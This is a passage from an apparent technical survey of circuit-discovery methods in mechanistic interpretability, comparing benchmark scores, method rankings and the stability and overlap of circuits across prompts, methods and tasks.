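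A method can do well on one score and poorly on the other. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 20% of the edges, 2 at 50% and 1 at 100%. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 1.05, slightly better than the 1 that circuits matching the model at every size would get. The CMD is 0.60, not much better than the 0.7 or so that a random ranking gets.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges take up half the horizontal axis, while those with less than 1% take up under a hundredth of it, so finding an excellent small circuit barely improves a method's score.

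#### The original ranking

This table gives the CMD scores of the main methods on four of the benchmark's combinations of model and task.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Llama-3.1, ARC (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| UGS (learned mask) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
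| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average on both CMD and CPR. UGS, which trains a mask over the edges, came close but needs too much memory for the larger models. Information flow routes, which keep an edge when the sender's output resembles the receiver's input and involve no intervention, usually worked less well. Whole-node circuits did poorly because MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, so they reach the size limit quickly.

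Exact patching was the best method on the IOI task in GPT-2 but did poorly on the same task in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result: they had to use fewer prompts because the method is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. So even perfectly accurate scores for single units, which Zhang and Wang's proposed corrections aim for, might not produce the best circuit.

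The choice of ablation also affected the scores. EAP scored 0.03 on GPT-2's IOI task with corrupted prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation. MIB tests every circuit with corrupted prompts, so methods that also use them to search for circuits have an advantage.

### Results on MIB since 2025

Three teams entered eight circuit methods in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on the private test set.

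Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a method that learns a mask over edges. On IOI, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG. They submitted results only for these two small models.

Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but noticed that an edge could look helpful on one sample of prompts and harmful on another, so they resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. Their method's CMD was at most 0.04 on IOI and arithmetic, but 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, where EAP-IG scored 0.14.

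Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the IOI task, their method did well for GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02, but less well for Qwen, with a CMD of 0.57.

Several methods are already within 0.03 of a perfect CMD score on IOI, which leaves little room for improvement. A CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 can't describe the same set of circuits, because if the average faithfulness is 2.43, the average distance from 1 is at least 1.43. The methods presumably select different edges for each score, leaving out harmful edges for CPR and including them for CMD.

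#### MAttr

The largest jump came in September 2026. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method, MAttr, learns one score for each unit:

1. Choose a circuit size k at random.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask that adds up to k, so that high-scoring units stay mostly intact and the rest move towards their corrupted values.
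3. Run the model and adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference.

Because k changes at every step, the scores have to work for circuits of all sizes, and each circuit contains the smaller ones.

This training goal is almost the same as CPR, so it should produce a high CPR. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits' average logit difference was several times the full model's. Such circuits could be useful for finding parts of a model that help with a task, but they don't closely describe how the model behaves.

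Arora and colleagues acknowledge both of CPR's weaknesses and add a score called compactness. It measures how often a circuit prefers the right answer, with more weight given to small circuits. On this score, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of unit.

#### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set. These circuits consisted of whole nodes. MAttr's CMD averaged about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, and JuntaLearner's averaged about 0.24. A random ranking of edges scores about 0.73. Most of MAttr's advantage on CPR came from its circuits exceeding the full model's logit difference, although they also recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes.

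JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets do the most damage. It starts with large sets, which can include a head and its backups, and gradually shrinks them. It can also keep later heads fixed at their original values so that backups can't compensate. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the name movers a combined effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With later heads fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, which puts the name movers first. However, fixing every eligible head lowered the scores on GPT-2 and Llama and gave mixed results on Qwen.

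In the main experiments, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested only attention heads, on five tasks in each of three models. They capped scores at 1 and averaged them over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

| Method | Faithfulness | Necessity | Task specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
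| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

EAP-IG, the original winner on MIB, comes last here. The units, models and summary score all differ, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does show that a ranking on one benchmark is a poor predictor of the ranking on another. Exact patching scores almost the same as JuntaLearner. On Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes, while JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on its slowest task, but exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

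### InterpBench and networks with known circuits

Faithfulness is an indirect test, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model. InterpBench, a collection of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem. For each transformer, they started with an algorithm, assigned its steps to particular components, and trained the transformer to match. During training, patching an assigned component has to change the output as the algorithm predicts, and patching any other component must not change the output.

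When the true circuit is known, researchers can check a method's ranking of edges against it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

Mueller and colleagues trained one such network on IOI and included it in MIB. EAP-IG with blended activations scored highest, at 0.81, followed by EAP with mean ablation at 0.78. EAP-IG with blended inputs, which had the best average on the real models, scored 0.71. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

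Exact edge patching scored only 0.28. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.72, so the problem looks systematic and not just noise. Using fewer prompts or testing edges one at a time could make a ranking worse, but it isn't obvious why either would reverse it.

Results from a network trained to contain one clean, known circuit deserve caution, because ordinary models have backup components and components that serve many tasks. Failure on a known circuit is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that succeeds there could still fail on an ordinary model.

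### CircuitKIT's comparison on GPT-2

In July 2026, Seth and colleagues compared CircuitKIT's six best-tested methods on the IOI task in GPT-2. They measured faithfulness under patching and zero ablation, as well as the running times and the overlap with 15 published heads mentioned earlier.

| Method | Patching | Ablation | Known heads in top 15 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 (60%) | 66 |
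| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 (60%) | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 (67%) | 140 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 (33%) | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 (13%) | 3,322 |

The ranking depends on the type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues warned. EAP-GP ties for first place under patching but is second to last under ablation. CD-T comes fourth under patching and first under ablation.

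CD-T's score is weak evidence that GPT-2 can do the task without the known heads. CD-T recovers the behaviour and none of its top 15 nodes are known heads, but the tested circuits were probably much larger than 15 nodes. The same setting kept 371 of 528 nodes (70%) in Llama-3.2-1B. Seth and colleagues don't give the number for GPT-2, but 70% would be about 109 of its 156 heads and MLP blocks. A circuit that large could easily include most of the known heads.

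#### ACDC's low score

ACDC took 50 times as long as EAP and scored worst on both tests. Seth and colleagues attribute the poor results more to their own set-up than to ACDC's search method. ACDC selects edges and has no target size, but the comparison required a fixed number of nodes. Its top 15 nodes include every head in layer 10 and no MLP blocks, which looks more like a side effect of converting edges to nodes than a finding about IOI.

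ACDC has done better in other tests. On the four larger Pythia models that Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC circuits of the size the search had chosen kept 79% to 99% of the accuracy, compared with 2% to 15% for EAP-IG. *IBCircuit* (2026), which compares methods by how well they recover published GPT-2 circuits, reports that IBCircuit did better than ACDC and the other baselines on IOI but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. ACDC is slow, but CircuitKIT's comparison isn't a good reason to think ACDC's circuits are bad.

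### The same method on six models

Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on six models, again at the setting that keeps 70% of nodes.

| Model | IOI, patching | IOI, ablation | Greater-Than, patching | Greater-Than, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
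| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Patching scores were all at least 0.91, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that the method works equally well on every model. Ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 and, taken alone, might lead the reader to conclude that the method fails on Gemma.

As in the pruning experiments, keeping 70% of the model makes a high patching score easier to get, because a method only has to avoid putting important nodes in the bottom 30%. Size doesn't fully explain the high scores, since random selections of the same size failed completely in seven of the twelve cases. But on Gemma's IOI task, the EAP-IG circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random one, so its perfect patching score is very little evidence that EAP-IG identified the important nodes.

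CircuitKIT's documentation includes another EAP-IG run on GPT-2, with a circuit size of 46 nodes, which scored 0.97 under patching and 0.33 under ablation. If 46 is the number of nodes kept, about 29% of the model, patching scores stay high even for a much smaller circuit, while ablation scores fall by half. Seth and colleagues describe their experiments as checks that the library works, not as a general ranking of methods. As the pruning results showed, a high faithfulness score also doesn't predict how well a circuit will guide changes to the model.

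### Why attribution graphs have separate scores

MIB can't score an attribution graph directly, because a graph describes a single prompt, while MIB averages over a dataset and requires one ranking for the whole dataset. A graph also has no corrupted prompt to supply replacement values. And its nodes are features at particular tokens, so there is no obvious way to compare the size of a graph with 200 features to that of a circuit with 1% of a model's edges.

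The replacement and completeness scores that come with graphs describe the frozen replacement model. Neither score measures whether the behaviour survives when the rest of the original model is switched off. Completeness here is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' criterion of the same name.

Arora and colleagues come closest to using one scale in *Matryoshka attribution*, where they applied CPR and compactness to circuits made of whole components, MLP neurons, a mixture of neurons and attention heads, or sparse autoencoder features. For features, they treated the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a separate unit with its own score, so a circuit had to include the error to benefit from it. Their method, MAttr, had the highest CPR for every type of unit.

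The study doesn't show whether features make better circuits than components. It tests features only on Llama-3.1-8B, and on different tasks from the component circuits. It also uses autoencoders instead of transcoders and doesn't include attribution graphs. A fair comparison would trace many prompts from one task, combine the graphs into a single ranking of features, and then patch everything outside the top features in the original model.

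### Comparing the three families

Benchmark scores can help a researcher choose between EAP and EAP-IG, but not between activation patching and an attribution graph. The second choice depends more on the available data, the model and the kind of evidence the researcher needs.

| | Activation patching | Gradient attribution | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Matched clean and corrupted prompts | Usually the same prompt pairs | One prompt, plus trained transcoders |
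| Compute | One run per unit and prompt pair; practical for about a thousand heads | A few passes for all units; seconds for every edge in GPT-2 small | Seconds to minutes per graph, but often hundreds of GPU-hours or more to train cross-layer transcoders |
| Units | Heads, MLP blocks and selected edges | Heads, edges, neurons and autoencoder features | Transcoder features at single tokens, with error nodes |
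| Model coverage | Any model whose activations the user can replace | Any model that also allows a backward pass | Models with a transcoder for every MLP block |
| Evidence returned | Measured effects in the original model, usually one unit at a time | Estimated effects, which need checking by patching | Exact direct contributions in a frozen copy, which need checking in the original model |

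## Whether circuits agree across inputs, methods and tasks

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly and still reveal little about how the model does the task. Suppose a search on IOI prompts finds a faithful set of heads and MLP blocks. If a search on addition finds nearly the same set, the model probably needs those units for any prompt. If a search on different IOI prompts finds a different set, the first circuit may be specific to the prompts used to find it, or an accident of the search. Faithfulness scores don't detect either problem, because they test one circuit on one task.

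### Reuse, overlap and specificity

To quantify these concerns, Li and Subramani find a separate circuit for each prompt by keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. Their task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits.

Reuse is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, E}, the task circuit is {A, B, C}. It contains all of the first circuit and two thirds of each of the other two, so reuse is 78%.

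To compare two circuits X and Y, researchers usually use the Jaccard index:

overlap = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Two circuits of ten units each that share five have an overlap of 0.33 (5 shared units out of 15 distinct ones), even though half of each circuit's units are also in the other.

The specificity gap is the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

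### Components recur but are not specific

Li and Subramani applied these measures to addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about colours, and the easy and challenge parts of ARC. They used 1,000 prompts per task to find the circuits and another 200 to test them. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
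|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani found that component circuits were stable from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits varied more across prompts but were more specific to their task. The pattern held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

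The high reuse and the low specificity probably both occur because EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks very highly. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and on average 20 to 24 of them were MLP blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits like these would overlap heavily for almost any two tasks.

The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, so their circuits could have differed more, but their specificity gaps were also small (between −0.6 and 2.7 points). In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, which is half of the model's total. Setting half of a model's MLP blocks to zero would probably harm its performance on almost any task.

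Addition was an exception. Ablating the components in its circuit that were not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. So component circuits can contain task-specific parts, but this test detected none for the other five tasks.

### A preliminary test with features

Li and Subramani tested whether features combine the stability of components with the specificity of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after every layer. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from the addition task. Reuse for components was at least 91% on every task. Features and neurons were about equally specific, though feature circuits had a tenth as many units.

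The IOI result shows that a task circuit can leave out the features that determine the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. That is plausible, because a feature for "Mary" would contribute little in a prompt that doesn't mention Mary.

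The test covers one model and no transcoders. The autoencoders also left up to 53% of the variance at one layer unexplained, and the experiment did not ablate that part.

### Two methods on the same task

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The method therefore predicts the circuit better than the task does, although EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks accounts for part of the 0.56.

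Ablation gives some reason to prefer EAP-IG for components. Ablating its circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating random components of the same types, by 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP's circuits, the difference was 11%. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had almost the same effect (49% and 50%) but an overlap of only 0.16, so two largely different sets of neurons can apparently matter about equally to the same task.

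### Different circuits with the same function

Makou and colleagues argue that low overlap is often harmless, because many circuits can do the same job and a search may return any of them. In their main task, copying, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They kept this rule fixed but varied the words across five conditions, four using words from different frequency bands in the training data and one serving as a mixed control. They ran ACDC 75 times, using three samples of prompts per condition on each of five Pythia models.

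The circuits' edges differed a good deal between word-frequency bands, with average overlap ranging from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. But repeated searches within one band differed almost as much, with overlaps from 0.79 to 0.38. Word frequency affected which edges ACDC chose, but much less than the choice of sample did.

The differences had little effect on what the circuits could do:

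- Edges that ACDC selected for only one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
- In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
- In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three searches on a band. Across the models, circuits still kept 99% to 102% of their accuracy on prompts from another sample of the same band.

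Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the answer followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, so these models seem to store the word to be copied in much the same form for both kinds of prompt.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a good control, but two rules in a tiny model are easier to separate than the overlapping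 mechanisms of a large one.

A smaller set of experiments on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits differed between bands but transferred well.

### What would decide between the two readings

Low overlap between two circuits could mean that the model handles the two sets of prompts differently, or that the search picked different edges from several that would have worked. The most useful test is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. If both still work, they probably use the same mechanism.

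Li and Subramani's neuron circuits need this test, which would involve keeping only the neurons found on one prompt, ablating the rest, and checking whether the model can answer another prompt. If it can, that would suggest that the 3.9% reuse mostly reflects arbitrary choices between similar neurons. The IOI feature result suggests otherwise, at least for the units that carry the answer.

A third possibility is that the model contains several independent routes to the same answer. Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but don't show it. To show it, they would have to disable one circuit and find that another still works. In their copying experiments, removing any one circuit left accuracy at or close to zero, so any alternative routes seem to share some essential steps.

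Two circuits with exactly the same heads could still compute the answer differently, so high overlap doesn't establish that they agree. Makou and colleagues describe work by Franco and others in which the same IOI head kept its general role but carried different signals for different sentence templates.

### Variation with data and settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half the mean effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean, so an average over a modest number of prompts can easily rank edges wrongly.

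They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Bootstrap resampling draws a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, with repeats allowed. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.44 |
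| New dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuit more than replacing them did. Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap score to noisy edge scores, but that doesn't explain why new datasets scored higher. The rows also aren't fully comparable, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

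The circuits also depended on the method's settings. On Greater-Than in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two configurations of EAP-IG gave circuits with 10 and 28 edges. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges, although both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts. The IOI comparison is less informative because none of its circuits explained the model well. They had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

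Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This threshold seems reasonable for claims about particular edges, but it is too strict for claims about function, because many of Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits would fail it.

A stable circuit can also be narrow. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the circuit that makes a model expect a person after "The victim was examined by the" but a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". EAP-IG circuits from three samples of prompts overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models, but they transferred unevenly to related tests of animacy. Every prompt used the same template, and the researchers kept only prompts on which the model clearly succeeded. This probably made the circuits look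 more stable than they would on varied text.

#### The effect of the sentence template

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates variation due to sampling from variation due to wording. To reduce the first kind, it introduces CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

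score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

In the earlier example with a = 3x², where EAP-IG's estimate was too low, CEAP's formula gives the true effect of 2 with enough steps. On samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with about the same amount of computation.

Better scoring didn't remove the effect of wording. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also depended on the template. Méloux and colleagues saw a much smaller effect from paraphrasing, perhaps because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets.

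This is consistent with the results of Makou and colleagues, who changed the words but kept the template. It also raises the question of whether circuits transfer between templates. *Demystifying Variance* reports one intervention that failed to transfer. Patching a circuit taken from one prompt was meant to promote plural verbs on another, but it made the model favour singular ones. A full set of transfer tests would show how common such failures are.

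### Statistical tests and certificates

In 2024, Shi and others proposed formal hypothesis tests for whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, necessary for it and minimal. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of this kind. Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests apply to a circuit already chosen. They don't measure whether another sample would have produced a different circuit.

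Makou and colleagues compared each circuit in their study with 100 random sets with the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would do so only about 1% of the time. Beating random sets is a low standard, though, because random edges often don't connect into a path from input to output.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search under 1,000 random masks that delete parts of the dataset, to obtain a guarantee rather than a probability. The guarantee covers a bounded number of edits to that dataset. In a test on image classifiers, 40 runs with different random seeds for each of 100 image classes gave an average overlap of 0.973, but the guarantee does not cover this agreement across seeds. A dataset of new templates could also require far more edits than the guarantee allows.

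Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks. Their first guarantee is that the circuit C stays close to the full model G for every input z in a chosen region:

‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an example input, ε is the size of the region around it and δ is the largest difference allowed. To prove this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full model, give both the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee requires the circuit to stay close to the model when the units outside it are patched with any values they could take on inputs from the region, not just with an average or the values from one corrupted prompt.

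The third kind of guarantee concerns minimality. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the logit difference, a second adds 2 and a third subtracts 2. Removing the second or third alone changes the result, so a search that tests one unit at a time keeps all three. Removing both leaves the result at 3. Hadad and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of circuit: those from which no single unit can be removed, those from which no group of units can be removed, and the smallest faithful circuit. ACDC's single pass doesn't guarantee even the first type.

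They tested their algorithms on vision models, where it is natural to guard against small changes to an image. Text is harder because the region immediately around a word's embedding usually contains no other word, so a guarantee of this kind wouldn't cover a paraphrase. Neither kind of certificate shows that a circuit is specific to its task.

### Combining graphs from many prompts

Attribution graphs are harder to compare, because the same step can involve different features at different tokens in different prompts. In the Dallas graph, a Texas feature is active at token 9, while the corresponding feature in a graph for a longer question about Oakland might be a California feature at token 12. Matching nodes by feature number and position would not pair these features, although both identify the state.

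Researchers have no standard way to merge such graphs, but they have tried several ways to combine evidence from single prompts. The simplest is to ignore token positions and keep the features that recur, as Li and Subramani did with autoencoder features. This method needs no labels, but in their IOI experiment it kept features that reflected the prompt template and lost the ones that determined the answer.

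Matching features by role makes it possible to compare circuits that use different features. Patel and colleagues' annotation pipeline grouped features by role for questions like the Dallas one, where the features had to differ between places. The matches depend on a language model's descriptions, so a wrong label can create false agreement or hide real agreement. The pipeline also matches groups of nodes without checking that the edges between them play the same part in each graph.

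Another option is to group the prompts first and build one circuit per group, instead of averaging over prompts that the model handles differently. Franco and others found that single-prompt IOI circuits fall into families, and *Demystifying Variance* found similar clusters by ranking every edge by its score on each prompt and comparing the rankings. Both studies used components, not transcoder features, so researchers using attribution graphs would still need a way to match nodes within each cluster.

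*Demystifying Variance* proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. A task's circuit would then be consistent across its prompts by definition, but the set might not match anything a person would call a task. Researchers also have no principled way yet to predict which templates belong together, so they would have to trace the circuit for a new prompt to find out which task it belongs to.
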